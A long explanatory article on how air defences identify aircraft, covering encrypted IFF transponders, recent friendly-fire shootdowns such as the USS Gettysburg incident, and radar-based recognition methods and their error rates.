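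If the check succeeds, the transponder sends three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. The correct delay depends on the question and the key. A forger who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right once, and a 1 in 65,536 (16⁴) chance of being right four times in a row.

The reply goes out in all directions, so the interrogator still has to work out which aircraft sent it. It subtracts the coded delay, finds the bearing and distance as civilian secondary radar does, and matches the reply to a radar track at that position.

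A reply can be attached to the wrong track. A beam 4 degrees wide is about 7 km across at a distance of 100 km. If a friend and an enemy are both inside it at about the same distance, one reply comes back for two tracks. Attaching it to the enemy's track marks the enemy as a friend and leaves the friend with no reply. Antennas also leak some energy sideways, which can trigger transponders on aircraft outside the beam. Many interrogators therefore send an extra pulse in every direction except the beam's, and a transponder that receives this pulse more strongly than the interrogation doesn't reply.

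### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The OTA study sorts attacks on IFF into exploitation, spoofing and denial. Exploitation means getting information out of the system. For example, an enemy who records and retransmits a valid Mode 4 question can make friendly aircraft reveal their positions. Spoofing means appearing friendly by recording or guessing a valid reply. Denial means stopping the system from working, most simply by jamming its frequencies.

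Mode 4 was vulnerable to all three. Crews changed its keys with printed lists and a mechanical device, so a recorded question could stay valid for some time. The OTA also reported that military users considered the system easy to jam.

The United States tried to fix this with Mark XV, a system whose codes were to change automatically, perhaps every second. The Pentagon cancelled it in December 1990 because of its complexity and cost. The armed forces needed at least 17,000 sets and could not have afforded one for every aircraft, ship and vehicle. Friendly forces without a set would not have answered, which would have undermined the system's purpose.

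Mode 5, the current NATO standard, took up several of the same ideas. The US armed forces planned to complete the switch by 2020. The exact waveforms and codes are secret, but the main differences are public:

| | Mode 4 | Mode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | Valid until crews load a new key | Also depend on the time of day, so a recording soon expires |
| Signal | Short, sharp pulses | Spread over a wider band |
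| Content of the reply | "Friend" | "Friend", with a number for the individual aircraft and, in the fuller version, its position |
| Aircraft close together | Replies can overlap | Transponders vary their timing to keep replies apart |
| Transponder on standby | No reply | Replies to a special last question, which a shooter sends just before firing |

Spreading the signal makes it harder to intercept and jam. The transmitter breaks each pulse into many short pieces in a pattern that depends on the code. A receiver that knows the pattern can align the pieces and add them together. Adding 100 pieces makes the signal's amplitude 100 times larger but the noise only about 10 times larger, because random noise partly cancels itself out. An enemy without the pattern can't do this addition and may not notice the signal.

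With time-dependent codes, a transponder that has an expired key or a badly wrong clock will reject genuine interrogation signals, even though its radio works.

### What a missing reply means

A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, provided the enemy hasn't captured a working transponder with its keys and the software has matched the reply to the right track. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Enemy aircraft don't answer, but neither do airliners, which carry no encrypted transponder. An ally may have no compatible equipment, and a friendly transponder may be broken, jammed, loaded with the wrong keys or switched off.

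Suppose a battery's radar is tracking 100 aircraft, including 60 friendly aircraft, 30 airliners and 10 enemy aircraft. Suppose also that nine in ten friendly aircraft answer, a figure the OTA used for illustration.

| | In the air | Valid reply | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Airliners | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Enemy aircraft | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 46 silent aircraft, 10 are enemies, or 22 per cent. The battery's query ruled out most of the friends but didn't help separate airliners from enemies, since there are still three airliners for every enemy among the aircraft that didn't answer.

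Civilian transponders can help identify aircraft that don't answer a military interrogation. If 28 of the 30 airliners pass the checks on their civilian signals, 18 unexplained aircraft remain, and 10 of them are enemies. A battery that fired at all 18 would destroy six friendly aircraft and two airliners. The proportions get worse when friendly forces control the sky. With 95 friendly aircraft and 5 enemies in the air, nine or ten friendly aircraft fail to answer, about twice the number of enemies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the OTA study concluded that failure to answer would probably not justify firing when most aircraft in the sky are friendly.

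Many friendly failures to reply are deliberate, not random as in the example. Several experienced pilots told the OTA that they turned off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace during the Vietnam War. Others said they did the same on later missions near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean, and pilots expected to do it long before crossing Soviet lines. They feared that an interrogation signal from the enemy, or even from their own side, would trigger a reply and give away their position. Mode 5 makes that less likely, but any reply is still a transmission that an enemy could detect.

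Switching off the transponder during a raid was a sensible precaution for each pilot, but it put returning aircraft at risk from their own side. They approached from the enemy's direction, and if a pilot forgot to switch the transponder back on, the aircraft looked to the defenders just like an attacker.

Visual identification can also fail. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters intercepted two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The F-15 pilots got no usable IFF identification, mistook the helicopters by sight for Iraqi Mi-24 gunships and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board, as The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* recounts. The missing identification had already suggested an enemy, which very likely affected what the pilots thought they saw.

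### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been attacking shipping and warships there with drones and missiles. Early on 22 December the cruiser's crew shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets and nearly hit another.

The US Navy released its investigation a year later, with many conclusions blacked out. The most detailed public account of it is The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew did not help plan the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on 21 December.

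Equipment on the cruiser USS Gettysburg had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the radio network that friendly ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had become unreliable on the ship. On the evening of the strikes it went down for about three hours, according to Air Force Times. The IFF system intermittently left old replies on the screen, failed to show Mode 5 replies, and failed to match some replies with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

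An old reply can be as useless as a missing one because it appears on the screen in a different place from the aircraft, much as a false satellite position does. After ten seconds, a jet flying at 130 metres per second is 1.3 km from where it replied.

Other equipment that could have helped was also limited that night. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

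The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him. As the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew watches the radar picture and controls weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Some of the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two jets on their way back to the carrier were labelled "unknown".

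The crew then mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, they fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at it. The jet's two aviators saw the launch and at first thought the target was a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers later pulled them from the water.

The crew of a second Super Hornet, about a minute behind, watched the explosion and then saw another missile turn towards them. Both were ready to eject, but the pilot told his weapons officer, "Give it one more second," and switched on the afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before falling into the sea. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

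Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and a legal officer with the carrier group had noticed friendly tracks on what the crew had called a cruise missile. But the group's battle watch captain did not give an order to stop firing for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reported. The cruiser's crew fired both missiles in about a minute, so an autonomous weapon would need to be able to receive such a call and act on it within seconds.

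### Who or what was to blame

The investigators held the captain responsible and found his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything he could have known. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly called the shootdown preventable, despite the pressure of combat. But the investigators also listed the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it.

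U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means crew members speaking up when they think a colleague is making a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF.

That omission matters because the IFF fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem of getting IFF to work with the rest of the Aegis combat system was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software repair was well under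 way, but did not say it was complete.

Fixing the software should make friendly aircraft go silent less often. It doesn't prevent a crew from classifying an unknown track as a cruise missile without good evidence, as this crew did. A jet coming in to land on a carrier descends towards the ships, much as a missile would, and the crew was expecting missiles. A program that treated any fast, descending, silent track as hostile would have made the same mistake, probably sooner.

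### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six aviators ejected and survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The cause was still under investigation when CENTCOM issued the statement. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

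The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter also pointed to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A video discussed in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) appears to show a Kuwaiti jet attacking an F-15E from so close that the pilot could probably have recognised it by eye, but nobody had confirmed that the video was genuine when the article appeared.

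Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and the Kuwaiti fighter's radar can interrogate a target automatically when it detects one. Nobody has publicly established whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, whether both sides had the same codes, or whether the Kuwaiti pilot sent an interrogation at all. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even if the F-15Es had their transponders off, "that's not a basis to engage those aircraft." He said allied pilots who get no friendly reply are supposed to fly closer and identify the aircraft by sight.

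In an interview on Iranian state television in June, three Iranian pilots claimed to have bombed an American base in Kuwait from two old F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet to avoid detection. According to Janes, they also claimed that the raid confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. The pilots had an interest in taking credit, but a real low-level raid would help explain why a Kuwaiti pilot was expecting enemy jets.

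Seven months after the shootdown, little new information was public. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three aircraft only as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait, without identifying the shooter or the cause. If the press accounts are right, a pilot made this mistake despite having a working radar and a good chance of seeing the target. Without the inquiry's findings, it is impossible to know whether IFF failed or someone ignored it.

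### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later CENTCOM gave a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the incident followed Iranian drone and missile launches towards merchant ships and American forces, and that a full investigation is under way. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) also treated the statement as confirmation of friendly fire.

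CENTCOM's assessment does not identify the other aircraft. Investigators' leading theory was that it was a second F-16, according to a New York Times report cited in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026). Fox News reported that the lost jet had been flying in a pair, according to *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026). Iranian media first claimed that an Iranian missile hit the jet, but Iran's military then also suggested mistaken identity.

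"Incorrect targeting" could cover several errors. The other pilot may have judged the F-16 to be hostile, or may have fired at a drone and the missile followed the F-16 instead. Only a mistake about the F-16's identity would be an IFF problem. Slayton found it unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly before it went down.

### What this means for airliners

In just under two years, the United States lost five fighters to friendly fire, all of types that carry encrypted IFF. All nine people aboard survived because they had ejection seats, which airline passengers do not have. Earlier, in 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado whose transponder failed to identify it as friendly, killing both crew members, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

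We can't tell from these cases how often air defences mistake airliners for enemies. An airliner has some advantages over a fighter returning from a raid, since it normally flies high and steadily on a published route and broadcasts its identity. But encrypted IFF, which gives a friendly jet a chance to identify itself, doesn't protect an airliner, because an airliner can't answer a battery's encrypted query even when all its equipment is working.

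Giving airliners encrypted military transponders would be a poor solution because the keys would have to reach airlines and maintenance crews all over the world, including in enemy countries, and anyone who obtained them could make a bomber look friendly. The transponders would also identify airliners as friendly when they are neutral. A digital signature on the civilian broadcast, like the one engineers are developing for ADS-B, would work better.

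An autonomous weapon should hold fire when it receives a valid military reply that matches the track. If it receives no reply, it should treat the track as unknown, however many times it has interrogated it, because repeated interrogation will not draw a military reply from an airliner or a broken transponder. A weapon with Mode 5 should also send the special final interrogation before any launch, since that can identify a friend whose transponder is on standby.

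The software must also detect when its own IFF has failed. If nine in ten friendly aircraft normally reply, and failures are independent, the chance that five known friends all fail to reply is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). A shared fault, such as a broken interrogator or an expired key, is far more likely. The weapon should then turn off autonomous firing and alert the crew. This test works only if the software has separate evidence that friendly aircraft are in the air. On the Gettysburg, where some of the crew thought every jet had landed, that evidence would have had to come from the carrier, whose flight controllers were still waiting for jets to land.

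## Recognising an aircraft by radar when it does not answer

An aircraft that does not answer interrogation still reflects radar waves, and its own radios and radar may be transmitting. A defender can compare these reflections and transmissions with records of known aircraft. In 1984 NATO set up a research group to work on identification by radar, because it thought the lack of a fast, reliable way to identify aircraft at long range was probably the most serious weakness in its air defences. The group's chairman described its findings in NATO's *Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998), a volume of symposium papers.

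The methods differ in how much detail they give. Flight behaviour gives a broad class, such as helicopter or fighter. An intercepted radar signal can identify the radar that sent it, the echo from rotating blades can identify the engine, and a high-resolution echo can identify the airframe. None of these methods shows who owns the aircraft or what its crew intends.

### How the aircraft flies

The easiest evidence to obtain is the aircraft's track, the record of its movement. A tracking program, usually a Kalman filter, predicts where the aircraft will be at the next echo. When the echo arrives, the program moves its estimate from the prediction part of the way towards the measurement, and moves it further if the radar is accurate. This gives a running estimate of position, speed and acceleration, with an error margin for each. The engineers Delhote and Moruzzis, who described a French test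 system in the NATO volume, expected height, speed, acceleration and path to separate only rough classes, such as helicopters, missiles and fighters.

A tight turn can show that an aircraft is not an airliner. An aircraft with speed *v* and sideways acceleration *a* flies a circle of radius *v*²/*a*. An airliner banking at 30 degrees accelerates sideways at about 5.7 metres per second squared, so at 250 metres per second its circle has a radius of 11 km. At the same speed, a fighter pulling five times the force of gravity flies a circle with a radius of 1.3 km. A turn that tight rules out an airliner if it is real, but a wide turn rules out almost nothing, because fighter pilots also fly gently for most of a flight. The tracking software can record a false sharp turn when two aircraft pass close together and it attaches the echoes of one to the track of the other.

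An aircraft's origin is often better evidence of its identity than its manoeuvres. The OTA's 1993 study, *Who Goes There*, pointed out that a radar plane can sometimes track a fighter from take-off, and few people would doubt the identity of one that left an enemy airfield. But if the fighter flies behind a mountain, or so close to another aircraft that the radar can't separate them, the next clear echo could come from a different aircraft. Origin is also weak evidence at airports where airliners and air force jets share a runway.

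### Signals the aircraft sends for its own purposes

Pilots use radar to find storms or targets, and radio to talk. A receiver on the ground can pick up these transmissions without sending anything itself. Each model of radar has characteristic frequencies, pulse shapes and pulse rates, which software can compare with a library of known radars. If the receiver picks up microsecond-long pulses at 9.4 GHz, one every 400 microseconds, the software searches for a radar with that frequency and pulse length that sends 2,500 pulses a second, then lists the aircraft that carry it.

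A single receiver measures the direction of a radar signal but not the distance to its source, so if two aircraft are on the same bearing, the signal could have come from either. Correctly matching the signal to a known type of radar identifies only the radar set, not the aircraft carrying it. The crew of the USS Stark detected a Mirage-type radar before the missiles hit, but the signal could have come from either a Mirage or a business jet fitted with that radar.

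The simplest way to defeat the method is to transmit nothing. *Who Goes There* raises the possibility of provoking a transmission, either by sending a false message that needs an answer or by appearing to threaten the aircraft so that the pilot turns on defensive equipment. That might work on a fighter, but an airliner has no equipment to warn its crew that a missile battery's radar is following it. The crew would therefore not react, and a disciplined enemy pilot would not react either.

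Small drones are easier to identify this way because many receive commands from their operator and send back video by radio. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, cut recordings of these signals into short slices, discarded those that held only noise, and turned the rest into images of frequency against time. Their neural network identified 25 types with 95 per cent accuracy. They also cite an earlier network whose accuracy fell from 99.7 per cent with two classes to 46.8 per cent with ten, so accuracy with a few types can't be used to predict accuracy with many.

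*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) notes that new drone hardware, firmware and models keep producing signal types that no classifier has been trained on. A drone that follows a stored route, or trails a fibre-optic cable back to its operator, may send no radio signal.

### What rotating blades do to the echo

A surface moving towards a radar at speed *v* raises the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 cm, so each metre per second adds 67 Hz, and an airframe approaching at 250 metres per second adds about 16,700 Hz. Some of the radar waves also enter the engine's air intake and bounce off the spinning fan or compressor blades behind it. Each blade that passes a given point changes the echo in nearly the same way, so the pattern repeats at the number of blades times the rotation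 rate. With 36 blades and 50 turns a second, that is

36 × 50 = 1,800 times a second.

The software removes the frequency shift caused by the aircraft's motion and plots the echo's strength at each frequency. The blades appear as lines spaced 1,800 Hz apart on both sides of the airframe's line. This spacing is the number of blades multiplied by the rotation rate, so it could come from 36 blades at 50 turns a second or 30 blades at 60. Slight differences between real blades add faint lines spaced at the rotation rate. If those lines are 50 Hz apart, dividing 1,800 by 50 gives 36 blades. The blade count stays the same when the pilot changes the rotation rate with the throttle.

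Separating lines 50 Hz apart takes about 1/50 of a second of steady observation. The radar also has to send pulses quickly enough, and a simple search radar that waits for echoes from 150 km away before sending the next pulse can send only 1,000 a second. At that rate, the 1,800 Hz line wrongly appears 200 Hz from the airframe's line. NATO's researchers therefore expected severe problems fitting such methods into search radars. They preferred radars that stay on one target, or electronically steered ones that can switch between tasks.

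Helicopter rotors are larger and turn more slowly. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) gives an example with four blades, each 7 metres long, turning four times a second. The tips move at 176 metres per second, and the pattern in the radar return repeats 16 times a second, so a radar needs a quarter of a second to record four repeats. *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands* (2026) reports measurements of three military helicopters at frequencies from 302 MHz to 27.1 GHz. Each helicopter had its own repeating pattern, but the typical spread in frequency was only 6 to 106 Hz because the blades moved mostly across the signal's path.

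The NATO group chose jet-engine modulation as its most promising technique and tested it in Germany in April 1989, with 23 aircraft of 16 types and six radars. It found the technique powerful and the reference library fairly simple, but the technique needed a strong echo and did not work from every direction. The curved intakes on stealthy aircraft can also keep radar waves from reaching the fan, so the fan produces no lines in the echo's spectrum. The detailed results went into a report classified NATO SECRET, and the error rates are not public.

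### The same engines on airliners and military aircraft

Blade lines should at least separate fighters from large transports, because an airliner's engine has a wide, slow fan and a fighter's has a small, fast one. They are much less reliable for telling apart types within those groups, since aircraft of one type can have different engines and different types can share an engine. Some F-16s have a General Electric engine, and others have a version of the Pratt & Whitney engine first used in the F-15.

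*Who Goes There* gives the example that matters most for airliners. The Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same Pratt & Whitney engine, which has the civilian name PW2040 and the military name F117. A radar that counted the blades perfectly would still have both aircraft on its list. A profile of the airframe could separate them, because the C-17 has a different shape and twice as many engines. That remedy fails for military aircraft that manufacturers build on airliner airframes:

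| Military aircraft | Civilian relative | Main differences outside |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 transport | Boeing 757 (engine only) | Whole airframe |
| KC-46 tanker | Boeing 767 | Refuelling boom under the tail |
| P-8 patrol aircraft | Boeing 737-800 | Wingtips, antennas, any weapons under the wings |
| C-40 transport | Boeing 737-700 | Almost none |
| Air force Il-76 | Cargo airline's Il-76 | Often only paint |

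In most of these pairs, the military aircraft may be a lawful target and the civilian one is not, but both have the same kind of engine and nearly the same shape. A refuelling boom or a missile under a wing adds a small reflection that a good radar might detect from a favourable angle. Radar cannot distinguish paint schemes, so for the C-40 and the Il-76 the defender has to rely on identity signals, flight plans or intelligence about that particular aircraft.

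### Measuring the aircraft's shape

A radar can separate two parts of an aircraft if their echoes arrive far enough apart. Parts a distance *d* apart along the line of sight return echoes 2*d*/*c* apart in time. A signal with bandwidth *B*, meaning the range of frequencies it covers, lets the receiver separate echoes about 1/*B* apart. Setting the two equal gives the range resolution:

Δ*R* = *c*/2*B*.

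A radar with a bandwidth of 1 MHz has a range resolution of 150 metres, so a 39.5-metre Boeing 737-800 fits inside a single range cell and looks like a point. At 300 MHz the resolution is 0.5 metres, and the same aircraft seen nose-on spreads over about 79 cells. The range profile is the strength of the echo in each cell, and it tends to peak at the nose, engine intakes, wing roots and tail.

In 1993 the OTA expected such radars to need pulses only a few billionths of a second long. A common solution now is to send a longer pulse that sweeps steadily through the frequencies, and to compress it by computer in the receiver. Long-range radars that bounce shortwave signals off the upper atmosphere can use far less bandwidth, and 10 kHz gives a range resolution of 15 km. *HF Radar Signatures and Their Use for Target Classification, Recognition and Identification* (2026) states that, despite many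 years of work, nobody has reported a satisfactory overall method for classifying targets with these radars.

To recognise an aircraft, software lines up the profile, adjusts for its overall strength, and then either compares it with stored profiles or passes it to a neural network trained on them. The software outputs an aircraft type and a score. NATO considered this method highly promising for aircraft of fighter size or larger, because it worked from all directions, needed only moderately strong echoes and ran in real time.

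The main difficulty is the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar sees the aircraft. A nose-on profile covers the length of the fuselage, while a side-on profile covers the wingspan. Small changes of angle also alter the profile. If two strong reflectors lie 10 metres apart across the line of sight, in the same range cell, their echoes add together or cancel depending on the difference in their distances from the radar. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a rotation of only about 0.04 degrees changes that difference by 7.5 mm, which is enough to turn adding into cancelling. For wingtips 34 metres apart, a rotation of one degree changes the difference by about 0.6 metres, which shifts a peak into another cell.

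One way to deal with this is to give the classifier the angle as well as the profile. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, tested this on two sets of measured profiles, from 100 and 93 ships, and on ten kinds of military vehicle. Knowing the angle raised accuracy by about 7 per cent on average. On the set of 93 ships, the accuracy of the best network for single profiles rose from 74 to 79 per cent with the true angle, and to about 76 or 77 per cent with an angle estimated from the ship's track. When the network could use a series of profiles, the estimated angle raised accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent.

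The gains on the set of 100 ships were larger, but Brient and colleagues warn that some ships may have appeared mostly from particular angles, which the network could have used as a shortcut. None of the data came from aircraft. A ship's track usually gives its heading to within a few degrees, but an aircraft banks and drifts with the wind. At 250 metres per second, a crosswind of 25 metres per second makes an aircraft's direction of travel differ from where its nose points by almost 6 degrees. The principle should carry over to aircraft, but the size of the gain may differ.

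### Radar images

A range profile has one dimension, and a radar can add a second if the aircraft rotates relative to it. Parts on one side then move towards the radar slightly faster than parts on the other, so their echoes differ in frequency. The resolution across the line of sight is λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the rotation in radians. A rotation of 3 degrees at a wavelength of 3 cm gives a resolution of about 0.3 metres, fine enough to show wings, engines and tail.

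This can work even when the aircraft flies in a straight line. The angle between the radar and a jet flying past at 250 metres per second, 50 km away, changes by 3 degrees in about ten seconds. A jet flying straight towards the radar at a constant angle provides no useful rotation, yet it is the one the defender most urgently needs to identify. If the aircraft manoeuvres, the image blurs unless the software works out exactly how it moved.

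The NATO group recorded radar profiles and images in trials in 1992 and 1993. The second trial included 13 types of aircraft and about 30 hours of flying. The images performed worse than the researchers had expected, which the group blamed on the imaging methods, the choice of features or a lack of data. A fighter's computers also could not produce the images in real time. Computers have improved greatly since, but radar imaging still needs the aircraft to rotate, which cameras don't require.

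### Why the library is never complete

Every method that compares an echo with known aircraft needs a library of signatures, and for range profiles that library becomes very large. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (Bi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated set with 52,844 profiles for each of 12 aircraft, covering 1,201 horizontal angles, 11 vertical angles and four combinations of polarisation (the orientation in which the radio wave vibrates). The horizontal angles span only 60 degrees, and the same spacing all the way round would take about 317,000 profiles per type.

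Those profiles describe one version of the aircraft, but manufacturers modify aircraft and air forces fit new equipment to old ones. Bombs or fuel tanks under the wings also change the echo. So does rain, as *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) notes. A classifier trained only on recordings from dry days may do worse in wet weather.

Enemy aircraft are the hardest to record because the defender cannot arrange for them to fly past its test radar. In 1998 NATO's experts agreed that the only practical source of data on them was modelling, either by measuring scale models or computing echoes from a digital design. Their chairman called creating a reference library a "still unsolved problem". *Large Language Models Can Achieve Explainable and Training-Free One-shot HRRP ATR* (2025) found that a lack of public range-profile data was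 still holding researchers back.

Simulated echoes are also easier to classify than real ones. When Bi and colleagues gave a conventional classifier 20 labelled examples of each aircraft type, it reached 98 per cent accuracy on simulated aircraft and 84 per cent on measured ones. They also described the main peaks of the echoes in text and asked GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, to name the aircraft. It was correct 86 per cent of the time on simulated data and 57 per cent on measured data. The two sets contain different aircraft, so simulation does not explain the whole gap. But the measured set should have been easier, because it has only three types and they look very different: a propeller-driven An-26 transport, a Yak-42 airliner and a Cessna Citation business jet.

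Training a classifier on recordings of a new aircraft type can make it worse at recognising the types it learned earlier. If a neural network trains only on the new type, it changes the connections it used for the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *P-SER*, Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026) started with two classes and added the others in stages, without keeping the old recordings. After eight updates on a simulated set of ten classes, their method was 81 per cent accurate, while two older methods had fallen below 50 per cent. On measured data with six classes, it was 77 per cent accurate after four updates.

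The data came from ships and groups of radar reflectors, which can imitate a ship. The test was stricter than many because it kept whole sectors of viewing angles out of the training data. A random split could have put nearly identical neighbouring profiles in both the training and test sets, making the method look better than it was. For a missile battery, 77 per cent after four additions is a poor result. Keeping all the old recordings and retraining from the beginning would be safer, if the owner is allowed to store them and has the time.

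### Recognition under jamming

An enemy that knows how radar recognition works can interfere with it. One kind of jammer records slices of the radar's pulse and sends them back with delays, which creates peaks in the radar profile where the aircraft has no parts. The radar can cut out the strongest jamming, but the gaps this leaves in the signal produce faint, regularly spaced copies of the real profile.

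In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network a description of this distortion along with the damaged profile. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined as many as four kinds of jamming with noise. Their network first tries to separate the aircraft's echo from the jamming and then classifies both.

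| Test | Aircraft | Accuracy | In harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, measured | 5 civilian types | 97% | 89% with unfamiliar jammer settings |
| Sun and colleagues, simulated | 6 military types | 97% | 84% with unfamiliar jammer settings |
| Zhao and colleagues, simulated | 12 types | 94% | About 76% with noise and jamming each ten times as strong as the echo |
| Zhao and colleagues, measured | 3 types | 96% | No separate figure |

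The other networks that Sun and colleagues tried fell to between 72 and 82 per cent on the measured airliners, so describing the distortion clearly helped. However, the jammer in these tests was a computer program that added interference to clean recordings, and the "unfamiliar" settings changed only the timing of that interference. A real opponent could devise a different kind of interference or deliberately copy an airliner's profile.

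The choice of aircraft limits the results in a more basic way. Sun and colleagues' measured set contains only civilian aircraft (the Airbus A319 and A320, the Boeing 737 and 777, and the CRJ900 regional jet), and their simulated set contains only military ones, such as the F-16 and the Tu-160 bomber. Because no test included both kinds, the results cannot show how often the network would mistake a civilian aircraft for a military one. Mistaking an A320 for a Tu-160 could kill everyone on board, so a defender needs the rate of that kind of error far more than the overall accuracy, which also drops with harmless errors such as confusing an A319 with an A320.

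### When the right answer is "none of these"

Most published accuracy figures come from *closed-set recognition*, in which every aircraft in the test belongs to a type the classifier was trained on. The classifier divides 100 per cent of its confidence among those types, so it must assign an aircraft of any other type to one of them, sometimes with high confidence. *Open-set recognition* adds another possible answer, "none of these types".

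One common method converts each training profile into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each type. It then records how far correctly classified examples of that type lie from the average, with emphasis on the most distant ones. A new profile that lies further from the average than almost all of these examples is classified as unknown. Lowering this distance limit rejects more profiles from types outside the training set, but also more from the known types.

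The following table uses invented numbers. The classifier was trained on the A320 and the Su-27 fighter, and the test contains 100 of each, plus 100 business jets of a type missing from the library.

| Classifier | Actual aircraft | Labelled A320 | Labelled Su-27 | Labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | A320 | 97 | 3 | – |
| Closed-set | Su-27 | 2 | 98 | – |
| Closed-set | Business jet | 30 | 70 | – |
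| Open-set | A320 | 91 | 1 | 8 |
| Open-set | Su-27 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Open-set | Business jet | 5 | 15 | 80 |

On the two known types, the closed-set classifier is right 97.5 per cent of the time and the open-set classifier 90.5 per cent. A buyer who compared only those figures would choose the closed-set classifier, even though it labels 70 of the 100 business jets as fighters. This misclassification would be unsurprising, because a business jet is closer in length to an Su-27 than to an A320.

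The open-set classifier still makes 15 such errors, and they matter more when civilian aircraft far outnumber fighters. If 1,000 A320s, 50 of these business jets and 5 Su-27s passed the radar, the classifier would label about 22 aircraft as Su-27s. Of these, 10 would be airliners, 7 or 8 business jets and 4 or 5 real Su-27s, so roughly four in five of its fighter labels would be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues ran an open-set test under jamming, with nine aircraft types the network had been trained on and three it had not. The network accepted 99.75 per cent of the known aircraft as known and classified 96 per cent of them correctly. Its score for separating known from unknown aircraft was 90.5 per cent, which means that in a random pair of one known and one unknown aircraft, it rates the unknown one as less familiar about nine times in ten. That is a good result for such noisy data. However,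 none of these figures gives the share of unknown aircraft that the network wrongly accepted at the threshold it used, and those aircraft are the potential false hostiles. A threshold that accepts nearly every known aircraft is likely to accept many unknown ones too.

Some classifiers also sort the drones they cannot identify. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) describes a system that groups them by the patterns their blades make in the radar echo. An analyst could use such a group to recognise that a new type of drone has appeared. The grouping does not show whether that type carries parcels or explosives, so every drone in the group is still unknown during an engagement.

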